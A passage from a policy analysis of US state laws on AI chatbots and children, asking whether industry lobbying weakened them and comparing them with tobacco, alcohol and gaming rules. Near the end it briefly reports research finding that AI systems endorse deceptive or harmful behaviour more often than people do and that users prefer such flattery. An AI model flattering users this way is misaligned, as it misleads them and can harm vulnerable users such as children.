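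Google supported the bill, but two trade associations it belongs to opposed it. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026) wrote for one of them, NetChoice, that the disclosure and crisis rules were thoughtful but that the bill went too far. The other, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Hawaii to protect only children under 13, which would have excluded Raine, who was 16, and Sewell Setzer, who was 14. The associations may have been speaking for other members, but Google could appear cooperative while groups it helps to fund argued for much weaker rules.

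### Chatbots inside other products

Nebraska's law exempts any chatbot that is a "feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program", provided that the larger product is not itself a conversational AI service. On a plain reading, this exempts Meta AI inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, My AI inside Snapchat, and Gemini inside Gmail or Google Docs. The law separately exempts voice assistants on consumer devices, such as Amazon's Alexa on a smart speaker. It still applies to ChatGPT, Character.AI and the separate Gemini and Meta AI apps.

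Google gave a sensible reason for such an exemption. In its Hawaii testimony, it pointed out that Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places and that Gemini can summarise a document in Google Docs. People using these features don't need a reminder every three hours that the AI is not a person. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, made a similar case for customer service chatbots.

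But the exemption depends on where a chatbot runs rather than what it does. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Those chatbots ran inside Meta's social media and messaging apps, where the exemption would apply. Meta said it had removed the passages. Legislators could have exempted document summaries and customer service by name, as Nebraska's law already does for customer service, and still covered a chatbot character on Instagram. The exemption also favours companies that already own popular apps, because Meta can offer a companion inside Instagram without following the rules that apply to a start-up with a similar companion in its own app.

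### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

The restriction on lawsuits prevents families from suing any company under the law, though it exempts no product. In Nebraska only the attorney general can enforce the law. Civil penalties start at $1,000 per violation but can't exceed $500,000 per operator, so a company reaches the limit after at most 500 violations. If it broke the rules with 500,000 children, the penalty would be no more than a dollar a child. The attorney general can also seek actual damages for people who were harmed, and the limit doesn't apply to those.

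Hawaii's law goes further and provides that nothing in it may "support a private right of action under any other law". It also preserves companies' duties under other laws, so a family could probably still sue for negligence but might not be able to use a violation of the chatbot law to help prove its case.

Companies argue that private lawsuits encourage weak claims. Leaving enforcement to state officials works only if they have the staff to investigate. Hawaii's consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator, but the final law included no money for them. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates for accountability in AI, testified that California, Oregon and Washington all allow private lawsuits over chatbots and that technology companies had been neutral on those provisions. If he is right, companies can accept such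 lawsuits when legislators insist.

Hawaii and Nebraska also protect a model's developer when another company builds a chatbot on it. Google proposed wording for Hawaii's version in March, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Aidgentic, a small company that builds software on other firms' models, had opposed the bill a month earlier, arguing that it could not fix flaws inside a model it did not control. An operator chooses the chatbot's personality and audience, so it should carry some responsibility. But a clause that puts all the liability on the operator leaves Google and OpenAI with none when their model fails inside a smaller company's product, which gives them less reason to fix the model.

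### What a company must know about a user's age

Nebraska's protections for children apply only when the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that an account holder is under 18. A child who uses ChatGPT without logging in therefore gets none of them. The company must still refer suicidal users to crisis services and disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, but this law does not require it to keep sexual content from that child. Google argued in Hawaii that companies can meet the requirements only if a user is logged in. That is true of parental controls, but a company can filter sexual content for every guest without knowing anyone's age.

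"Reasonable certainty" also leaves out many children who do have accounts. Suppose a company's age-prediction system gives each of 1,000 accounts a 70 percent chance of belonging to a minor. About 700 of them would belong to minors, but the company could argue that it was not reasonably certain about any of them. Tobin recommended covering users who a company "should reasonably know" are minors, and OpenAI already had a system for predicting age.

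Bagchi objected to Hawaii's language for the opposite reason. He told Transformer that it could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about behaviour, and that there was "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". The objection is serious because a company that can be punished for failing to recognise a child can easily defend itself by asking every adult for identification. Hawaii's legislature accepted this concern and wrote into the final law that regulation should avoid mandatory collection of identity documents.

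The objection is much weaker against a duty to use information the company already has. Jaisimha proposed defining "knows" to include any age a company has inferred for advertising or product development, and stating that nobody has to collect anything new. A company that estimates a user is 14 to choose advertisements could not then call the user's age unknown. Colorado and Georgia instead require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk that a feature will produce sexual content.

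### A stricter law in Connecticut

Tobey and colleagues single out Connecticut's law. Most states require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent certain replies, but Connecticut bars them from offering minors a companion chatbot at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot could engage in any of a list of harmful interactions. That list is longer than other states' lists. The law also bars offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with narrow exceptions. It is close to AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

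The difference matters most when a chatbot fails. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child's emotional dependence in one conversation out of 10,000. In Nebraska the company could argue that it took reasonable measures, and it would probably win if its filters were as good as its competitors'. In Connecticut the failure would be evidence that the harm was foreseeable, and the company might have had to keep children away from the chatbot. As with AB 1064, the benefit to children depends on whether companies make safer products or exclude teenagers. The law has not yet taken effect, so nobody knows which will be more common.

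Colorado's law falls between the two. Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), from a group that supported the bill, calls it the strongest chatbot law for children in the country. The parents of an 18-year-old who died by suicide wrote that it would create a "false sense of safety" and shield technology companies from liability, according to The Gazette's *Governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026). The law's effect will depend heavily on rules the state attorney general proposed in August. Under those rules, whether a company took reasonable measures would depend on how well its safeguards worked and how it tested, monitored and corrected them. If the final rules keep those factors, a company will need evidence of results as well as a written policy.

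### Moving the age check to phones and app stores

Every one of these laws has to settle who finds out a user's age. California's AB 1043, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and which starts in January 2027, gives the job to the companies that make operating systems, mainly Apple, Google and Microsoft. It works in these steps:

1. Whoever sets up an account on a phone or computer enters the user's birth date or age.
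2. The operating system converts it into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. An app requests the range when the user downloads and opens it.
4. The app's developer then has actual knowledge of the user's age range and must follow any law that protects children of that age.

The app learns the age range but not the birth date, which answers part of Bagchi's objection. The weakness is that nobody checks the birth date entered at setup. A parent setting up a child's first phone will probably enter the right one, but a 13-year-old setting up an old laptop may not. The system is still harder to evade than asking in every app, since a child would have to lie once at setup rather than whenever a game or chatbot asks. Colorado has passed a similar law, SB 26-051. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, a developer there can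 ignore the signal if it has reliable evidence that the user is a different age.

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Meta has promoted this approach for several years, arguing that parents should be able to approve apps in one place. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of child-safety groups that campaigns for such laws. Many of its members had wanted these laws for their own reasons, as Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays. Apple and Google opposed the Texas law, and a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect.

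| | Who establishes the age | If the age is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, without a device signal | The chatbot company | The chatbot company must show that its determination was reasonable |
| AB 1043 | The account holder, through the operating system | An operating system company that acted in good faith is not liable |
| App-store laws | Apple or Google, through the store | The store may be liable, and an app can generally rely on what the store told it |

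The last row shows the benefit to Meta most clearly. Apple and Google would pay for verification, hold the sensitive documents and be responsible for mistakes, while Meta would receive the result. However, Meta could no longer say that it did not know a user was 12. Google and Meta disagreed about app-store laws, but both supported AB 1043, which requires no documents from anyone.

The laws may still be good for children. One check on the device may protect a child better than many careless ones, and it spares families from giving identification to every app. But the check doesn't make Instagram or a chatbot any safer for a child whose parent approves the download. Legislators who have passed an app-store law may also feel that they have solved the problem. The laws also burden small competitors. AB 1043 covers any operating system, and volunteers who develop versions of Linux, a free system,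 objected that they have no accounts or staff to comply.

### Chatbot bills in Congress

The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age rather than rely on what the user tells them, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. A company that knowingly offered minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide could face a criminal fine of up to $100,000. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in spring 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

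The privacy objection applies fully to the GUARD Act, since adults would have to prove their age to use a chatbot. A rival House bill, the SAFE Bots Act, avoids this objection because it requires much less. Chatbots would have to tell known minors that they are not human, give them crisis contacts and suggest breaks after three hours. The bill would also block state laws on the same subjects. Tobacco companies sought the same combination of mild duties and preemption in the 1990s, although the resemblance does not show that AI companies wrote the bill. In September 2026 Congress was still considering several chatbot proposals.

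### Preemption and the exception for children

Technology companies have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Within weeks OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law to override them.

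The order made an exception for child safety. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) calls the exception important because nearly every state chatbot bill focuses on minors. MultiState says it cleared the way for both Republican and Democratic states to pass chatbot laws in 2026. But the exception appears in the instructions for drafting a federal law, and the order does not clearly apply it to the Justice Department's lawsuits.

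It is also unclear what counts as child safety. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that their AI Transparency Act was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish plans for protecting children and preventing disasters. In the same month Nebraska considered LB 1083, which combined similar duties, and its sponsor said it complied with the order because it concerned minors. A state that wants to be safe from challenge therefore has a reason to write a narrow law about children and leave out duties that protect everyone.

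A federal child-safety law could override state ones even if Congress respects the exception. The White House was already offering Congress such a trade in June 2026, and MultiState notes that the GUARD Act might displace state chatbot laws. The effect depends on whether Congress sets a minimum that states can exceed or a limit that they can't. If the GUARD Act set a minimum, Nebraska's children would gain a ban on AI companions and California could keep its time limits. If the SAFE Bots Act set a limit, California could lose the parts of Adam's Law that cover the same subjects, possibly before the first audits.

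Companies are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a single national standard. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races through committees it had set up. In the same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes blocking state laws without a strong federal one. The donations show what the companies want from legislators, but it is much harder to tell whether they have changed any votes on chatbot bills, because legislators of both parties already had strong reasons to support protections for children.

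## What the cases share, where they differ, and the signs of capture

The table compares the historical cases. It includes the American drinking age of 21, which the drinks industry opposed, as an example of what a rule can do without the industry's help.

| Rule | Who drafted it | What it asked, and of whom | Effect on children | Effect on incumbents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco prevention campaigns | Cigarette companies | Children to wait, parents to talk to them | No fall in smoking found; possibly some harm | Better image; an argument against laws | Strong on motive, moderate on effect |
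| State laws on tobacco sales, 1990s | Legislators, often from industry text | Clerks to check ages, minors not to buy | Very little | Protection from stricter town rules | Strong on the clauses, mixed on smoking |
| 1998 tobacco settlement | Companies and states | Companies to pay and limit marketing; others to make deposits | Less smoking, through higher prices | Some protection from cheaper rivals | Good on prices, fair on market shares |
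| 2009 federal tobacco law | Philip Morris, a health group and Senate offices | Manufacturers to limit marketing and get new products approved | Modest benefit, some of it very late | Protection from new cigarette brands | Fair |
| State tobacco age of 21 | Campaigners, with Altria's support by 2019 | Shops to refuse under-21s | Probably less smoking | Fewer local rules in some states | Fair |
| African alcohol policies | SABMiller | Drinkers to be responsible, brewers to regulate themselves | None measurable | Little, since only Lesotho adopted a draft | Strong on authorship, weak on motive |
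| American drinks advertising codes | Trade associations | Companies to advertise to mostly adult audiences | Exposure rose | An argument against laws | Strong on exposure, absent on drinking |
| Drinking age of 21 | Congress | Shops and bars to refuse under-21s | Fewer deaths | Lost young customers | Strong on direction, disputed on size |
| British betting slogan and television ban | Betting companies | Gamblers to stop in time, bookmakers to stay off television during matches | Fewer advertisements; effect on gambling unknown | Savings on advertising; possibly a delayed law | Strong on the slogan, for adults only |
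| American sports-betting laws | Legislators, with casinos and online operators | Bookmakers to buy licences and check ages | Unknown | Fees and delays that suited large firms | Weak |
| American game ratings | Publishers, under threat of a federal commission | Publishers to submit games, shops to refuse under-17s | Far fewer sales of M-rated games to minors | Help in resisting state laws | Strong for shops, up to 2013 |
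| British loot box principles | Ukie and game companies | Companies to disclose loot boxes and get parents' consent | Almost none | A postponed law | Strong on compliance |

Among the rules that companies helped write, only the American video game ratings came close to protecting children without entrenching established companies, and even they gave publishers a useful argument against state laws. The drinking age did protect children without entrenching anyone, but brewers had opposed it.

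The 1998 settlement and the 2009 Act protected children and entrenched incumbents. So did the tobacco age of 21 in states that paired it with preemption of local rules. The British television ban probably did both, if seeing fewer betting advertisements counts as protection.

Most of the other rules entrenched incumbents and did little or nothing for children. This group includes the tobacco campaigns, the sales laws of the 1990s, the drinks codes, the betting slogan and the loot box principles. They mainly helped companies avoid stricter laws and seldom kept competitors out. The African drafts neither entrenched incumbents nor helped children, because one government adopted its draft without carrying it out and the others did not follow theirs. There is too little evidence to classify the sports-betting laws.

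Where co-authored rules worked, companies were bargaining with someone who could hurt them. State lawyers had sued the cigarette makers before the 1998 settlement, senators had a bill ready when publishers created the game ratings, and Philip Morris needed health groups' support to get a federal law passed. By contrast, cigarette companies wrote their campaigns alone, and SABMiller worked with governments that had no competing draft. The British loot box group included officials, but ministers had set no standard that companies had to meet.

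### Testing the signs on the historical cases

Eight features recur in the rules that served companies better than children, so each is a possible sign of capture. A feature is a useful sign only if it is rarer among rules that worked.

| Possible sign | Example among rules that did little | Example among rules that protected children |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter rule displaced | Local tobacco ordinances; a British loot box law | The senators' bill on game ratings |
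| Preemption or lock-in | State tobacco sales laws | Texas's tobacco age of 21 |
| Limits on lawsuits | The 1965 cigarette warnings, whose effect on children is uncertain | The 1998 settlement, which ended the states' own claims |
| Main product or channel left out | Where advertisements ran, in Australia's early drinks code | Menthol cigarettes, in the 2009 Act |
| Duties on parents, children or shops | Tobacco campaigns and sales laws | Game ratings; the drinking age |
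| Undisclosed funding | The Tobacco Institute's foundation for family education | None documented, though the 2009 Act grew out of secret talks |
| No independent measure of harm | Tobacco campaigns | None, though the game surveys measured sales and not harm |
| Costs that fall hardest on small firms | Rare, because these rules cost companies little | Approval of e-cigarettes under the 2009 Act |

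Lack of independent measurement was the sign that best separated empty rules from protective ones. Sales of M-rated games to minors fell steeply while the FTC was sending in young shoppers and publishing results for named chains. Tobacco sales to minors fell once Congress required inspections. But measurement alone was not enough. Xiao and Lund carefully measured compliance with the loot box principles, and little changed, because they had no power over the companies. The FTC had that power over alcohol advertisers, but the industry had set the wrong target, and children saw more advertisements as compliance improved. Protective rules seem to need an outsider who measures something close to the harm and somebody who can punish a bad result.

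Leaving out the main product or channel was nearly as informative, and the 2009 Act is an unusually clear test. Its ban on strawberry cigarettes, which few people smoked, soon took effect, but the Act exempted menthol, which was still on sale in most states 17 years later. Broader rules did better. The console makers required a rating for every game, and the drinking age covered every kind of alcohol.

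Both groups include rules that displaced a stricter one, as the American game ratings did when they began. Several states later passed laws against selling violent games to minors, and California defended its law in court until 2011, whereas in the loot box case British ministers said they would not legislate for the time being. The importance of a continuing legal threat is less certain than this contrast suggests, because American shops were still refusing to sell such games to most minors two years after the Supreme Court ended the threat.

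Preemption also appeared in both groups. A state's age limit can still work under preemption, but towns cannot pass stronger rules, and preemption is slow to undo. It is therefore a better sign of how long a weak rule will last than of whether a rule is weak.

A duty on shops is not a reliable sign of capture on its own. Woodridge, "It's the Law", the drinking age and the game ratings all relied on clerks to refuse children, but they differed in whether anyone checked the clerks. Duties on parents and children have a worse record, perhaps because nobody can inspect a family. In the loot box case, no game complied with the parental consent rule.

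Limits on lawsuits are hard to judge from these cases, because inspectors and agencies did most of the enforcing. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that litigation eventually exposed information the tobacco companies had hidden. A clause that blocks lawsuits can therefore both reduce what a company pays and keep its documents private.

Hidden funding is good evidence of what a company wanted but weaker evidence of what a rule did. Industry openly funded both the useless betting slogan and a British alcohol course that may have delayed children's first drink. Costs that burden small firms can help show that a rule entrenches large ones, but not that it is empty. If anything, they suggest that the rule protects children, because a rule has to demand something before it can cost anyone much.

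The signs of capture come from about a dozen cases whose results were already known, so they were bound to fit those cases fairly well. The same objection applied when DiFranza sorted tobacco programmes by whether they had succeeded. Chatbot laws are a better test, because nobody knows their results yet.

### The signs in Adam's Law and the Oregon-type bills

The six Oregon-type bills share the structure of Oregon's chatbot law but add limits on companies' duties. Five became law. Arizona's passed both chambers but was vetoed, according to *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The section numbers below come from the enacted text of Adam's Law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

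| Sign | Adam's Law | Oregon-type bills |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter rule displaced | Present: the August amendments removed the duty of care and punitive damages | Present in Hawaii and Nebraska, where stricter rival bills did not survive intact |
| Preemption or lock-in | Absent: section 21817 adds the law's duties to those in other laws | Unclear: Hawaii's law keeps companies' other duties, but a federal law could override them all |
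| Limits on lawsuits | Present: section 21816 lets families sue over only five listed duties, for actual damages | Present: only the attorney general enforces Hawaii's and Nebraska's laws |
| Main product left out | Absent: the definition covers chatbots able to sustain a relationship, probably including ChatGPT | Present in most: Nebraska exempts a "feature within another software application" |
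| Duties on parents, children or shops | Absent: section 21812 puts the duties on the company, and its default limits apply even if no parent acts | Present in a new form: Hawaii and Nebraska protect a model's developer when another firm builds the chatbot |
| Undisclosed funding | Unclear: OpenAI's money surprised some partners in the ballot campaign, but nothing similar is known about the law | Unclear: critics allege the use of proxy groups, without documents |
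| No independent measure of harm | Unclear: section 21814 requires audits, but of policies and practices | Present: companies report their own referrals to crisis services |
| Costs that fall hardest on small firms | Unclear: section 21814 spares firms under $500 million from audits until 2032, but other fixed costs apply to all | Present: exempting chatbots inside other products favours firms that own popular apps |

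Adam's Law does well on coverage, one of the two signs that best separated the historical rules, but its record on measurement is doubtful. An auditor must report whether the company adopted and followed the required policies, and describe the tests of its safeguards, but need not estimate how many children the chatbot harmed. The company may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets. The company then writes the summary for the Attorney General, and an officer vouches for its accuracy, though "not under penalty of perjury". According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), an earlier version would have required the Attorney General to publish a yearly report on the audits. The enacted law does not.

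One public measure survived. SB 243 requires companies to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, and the office must post data from these reports online. Adam's Law amends a different section of SB 243 and leaves this duty in place. The companies will supply the data themselves, which is a serious limitation. But if the office publishes figures for each company, outsiders could compare the companies, much as parents could compare game shops in the FTC's results.

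The Oregon-type bills do badly on both coverage and measurement. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that some laws enacted this year will exempt most of the popular chatbots from their rules. Georgia's bill is an exception because it did not exempt chatbots housed inside another service. Transformer explains that companies covered by these laws typically have to report to the state how often they referred users to mental health services. A rising count could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing them, so it is a poor measure of harm without an outside check.

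The bills differ from Oregon's law on the right to sue. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed private lawsuits as the means of enforcing Oregon's law. As of 18 March, it listed the attorney general as the only enforcer of the similar bills in Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho. A rival Hawaii bill, HB 1782, allowed both kinds of enforcement. Legislators who only borrowed from Oregon would have had no reason to make the same change in four states, but they could have borrowed this part from New York's 2025 law, which also relies on the attorney general.

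Similar wording can have other innocent explanations. The sponsor of Colorado's bill told The Colorado Sun that the bill incorporated parts of other states' measures. No company or organisation had registered to lobby against it when the newspaper reported on it, which could mean that companies liked the text or had not yet read it.

Legislators can also strengthen such a bill by amending it. Colorado's original bill required companies to try to prevent sexually explicit content. The state Senate then amended it to require chatbots to shut down any conversation that turned sexual, according to the Miami Herald. Senator Kyle Mullica, who proposed the change, cited the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from his district who had used Character.AI's chatbots. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, still opposed the bill.

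Public Citizen's tracker gives a rough idea of how often milder bills have passed. It puts bills that protect minors from "extreme harms", such as encouragement of suicide, in one group and stricter bills that also restrict manipulative features in another. In 2026, up to 23 June, seven bills on extreme harms became law and 13 failed. Of the bills that fully covered manipulative features without letting parents waive the protection, one became law, in Washington, and 13 failed. California's SB 1119, which the tracker puts in the stricter group, has since been signed.

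These figures do not show that companies caused the difference. Mild bills usually pass more easily, and Public Citizen, which offers legislators its own model bill, chose the categories. The categories are also based on which harms a law covers, not how strictly it treats them, so Connecticut's law is in the milder group although it demands more of companies than most. Still, stricter alternatives were available. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill endorsed by more than 70 organisations, treats a chatbot as a product whose maker is liable for defects, as with a faulty airbag.

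Placing duties on another company is one of the signs because cigarette manufacturers did something similar with shops. In Hawaii and Nebraska, a start-up that builds a companion on a large firm's model carries most of the legal risk, although the model's developer earns money from every conversation. Adam's Law also places its duties on the company that offers the chatbot, but it has no clause protecting the model's developer. The distinction makes little difference for OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT itself.

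Adam's Law does limit lawsuits in a less obvious way. Section 21816 bars private plaintiffs from using a violation as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which they often use against businesses. It does not affect families' other claims or public prosecutors' powers.

Neither Adam's Law nor the Oregon-type laws can lock in their terms as the tobacco preemption clauses did, because a state legislature can amend them in any session. The danger of lock-in comes from Congress. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general warned Congress that overriding state AI laws would have "disastrous consequences", according to JD Supra. Preemption is therefore the sign of capture most likely to change after the laws are in force. Some have not yet taken effect: WashU Law's list of AI legislation gives start dates of 1 January 2027 for Oregon's law and 1 July 2027 for Idaho's and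 Nebraska's.

### Research on company influence over AI policy

Researchers use the term "corporate political activity" for everything companies do to shape policy, including lobbying, donations, funding research and public campaigns. Most studies of it are about tobacco, alcohol and food companies. Studies of it in AI policy are recent and mostly describe tactics, not their effects.

In an early study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They excluded anyone working at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried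 about how much influence companies had.

Interviewees most often described companies setting the agenda (15 of 17 interviews) and advocating directly to officials (13). Ten mentioned influence through universities, and nine mentioned companies controlling what information officials receive. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run can cost a billion dollars. The chatbot laws fit these expectations quite well. Adam's Law and the Oregon-type laws contain several clauses that weaken enforcement, but no licence or fee like those that kept small firms out of sports betting.

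One former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they spend little on compliance while competitors have to catch up. OpenAI's letter on SB 1119 is consistent with this, since ChatGPT already had several features the bill required. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* is also consistent with it. It asks Congress to ban game-like rewards and to require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, as well as a pause and referral when a user raises self-harm. The Oregon-type bills have similar disclosure and crisis duties. But a sensible legislator might well choose the same duties, and a law that spreads good practice to careless companies is useful even if it costs the market leader nothing.

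Wei and colleagues also found that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. This partly matches Google's record in Hawaii, where the company supported the bill while two of its trade associations opposed it.

The study is limited to opinions experts gave in 17 interviews almost three years ago, before any state had a chatbot law aimed at protecting children. The interviewees were mostly outsiders, and Wei and colleagues point out that most information about industry influence is not public.

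Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies can capture policy, drawing partly on research into the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 articles they also found arguments used to justify such influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation. They conclude that capture is an emergency.

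The list is useful for recognising tactics, and includes several from the historical cases, such as organising small businesses to oppose a rule, as Philip Morris did with shopkeepers in Ohio. The count is much less useful as a measure of capture. Researchers picked 25 of the 100 articles from a set about influence on regulation and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles and only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article, and before discussing it they identified exactly the same tactics in only 21 of the 100 articles and no tactic in common in 35.

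Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list also includes exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining about unfair rules. A company can do both without changing any law, so Carpenter and Moss would not call either capture without evidence that policy had changed. The Reuters articles date from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, before the chatbot laws.

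*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones to keep competitors out. Adam's Law supports this view in one respect, because it exempts small firms from audits for three years. The exemption for chatbots inside other products does favour large firms, but by relieving them of duties, not by imposing costs on others. For AI, both the research and the texts point more towards weak rules than towards rules too strict for small companies.

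### How far the analogy holds

Children can benefit from chatbots in ways they can't from cigarettes. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he wrote that young people need to learn to use AI safely, and that the state could not prepare them by "preventing their use of these tools altogether", according to the California Legislature. A cigarette company loses a customer when it protects a child from smoking, but a chatbot company may keep one when it protects a child from a harmful conversation, as a game shop did when it sold a 15-year-old a different game. This weakens the prediction that industry-written rules will be empty. The benefits to children also give companies a better argument against strict rules than tobacco companies had, and legislators may find it hard to tell a limit that would deprive children of something valuable from one that would only reduce use.

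A company can also redesign a chatbot, and an update can reach every user in days. Cigarette makers could not remove the danger from their product and still sell it. A law can therefore require AI companies to make a safer product instead of relying on clerks to keep children away. This also weakens the tobacco prediction. But loot boxes were just as easy to change, and companies left most of them unchanged because they were profitable.

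Some harmful chatbot features may be profitable too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research by Stanford computer scientists that found AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to use them more. A company that removes this flattery might lose users to one that keeps it, so it has more reason to resist a voluntary standard than a law that binds all its competitors. Updates can also undo safeguards, so Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before any substantial change, and an audit if the assessment finds greater risk to children.

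Officials need more technical help with chatbots than they did with cigarettes, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI, which strengthens the prediction. In Hawaii, Google told legislators that a duty to prevent suicidal content was technically infeasible, and a committee with no engineers of its own would have struggled to check that. But legislators needed no technical knowledge to judge the clauses that most often weakened the chatbot laws, such as those on whether families can sue or whether a chatbot inside Instagram should be exempt.

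AI companies also hold better evidence of harm than the earlier industries did. Cigarette makers never saw children smoke, but chatbot companies can search their records for conversations about self-harm. An independent auditor could check a sample of these conversations, with names removed, and estimate how often the safeguards failed. Children's privacy would need protection, but the practical obstacles are smaller than those the FTC overcame by sending teenagers into shops. Omitting an independent measure of harm from a chatbot law would therefore be harder to excuse than in the earlier cases.

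The evidence about companies' motives is much weaker for AI than for tobacco. Without the tobacco industry's internal documents, Philip Morris's campaigns might have looked like sincere efforts that failed. The evidence on AI companies consists of testimony, letters, published drafts and a few accounts from people close to the negotiations. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, and some may eventually produce internal documents. But Character.AI settled several cases in January 2026, and a settlement before trial usually keeps most of the evidence out of public view. The lack of internal documents weakens any claim that a particular company intended to capture a law, but it isn't evidence about whether the law was captured.

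The historical cases may also exaggerate how often industry-written rules fail. Researchers had good reason to study tobacco, since the industry's papers were available and its products killed people, but few scholars write about a trade association's code that works. This could distort the failure rate considerably. If companies co-wrote 100 rules and 30 failed, researchers who studied half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes would examine 15 failures and 7 successes. They might conclude that 68 percent of such rules fail, when the true figure was 30 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

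The record could also understate industry influence, because it leaves out influence that stayed hidden. Bakke and Endal identified SABMiller as the source of two alcohol policies only because the company's name was still in the file properties.
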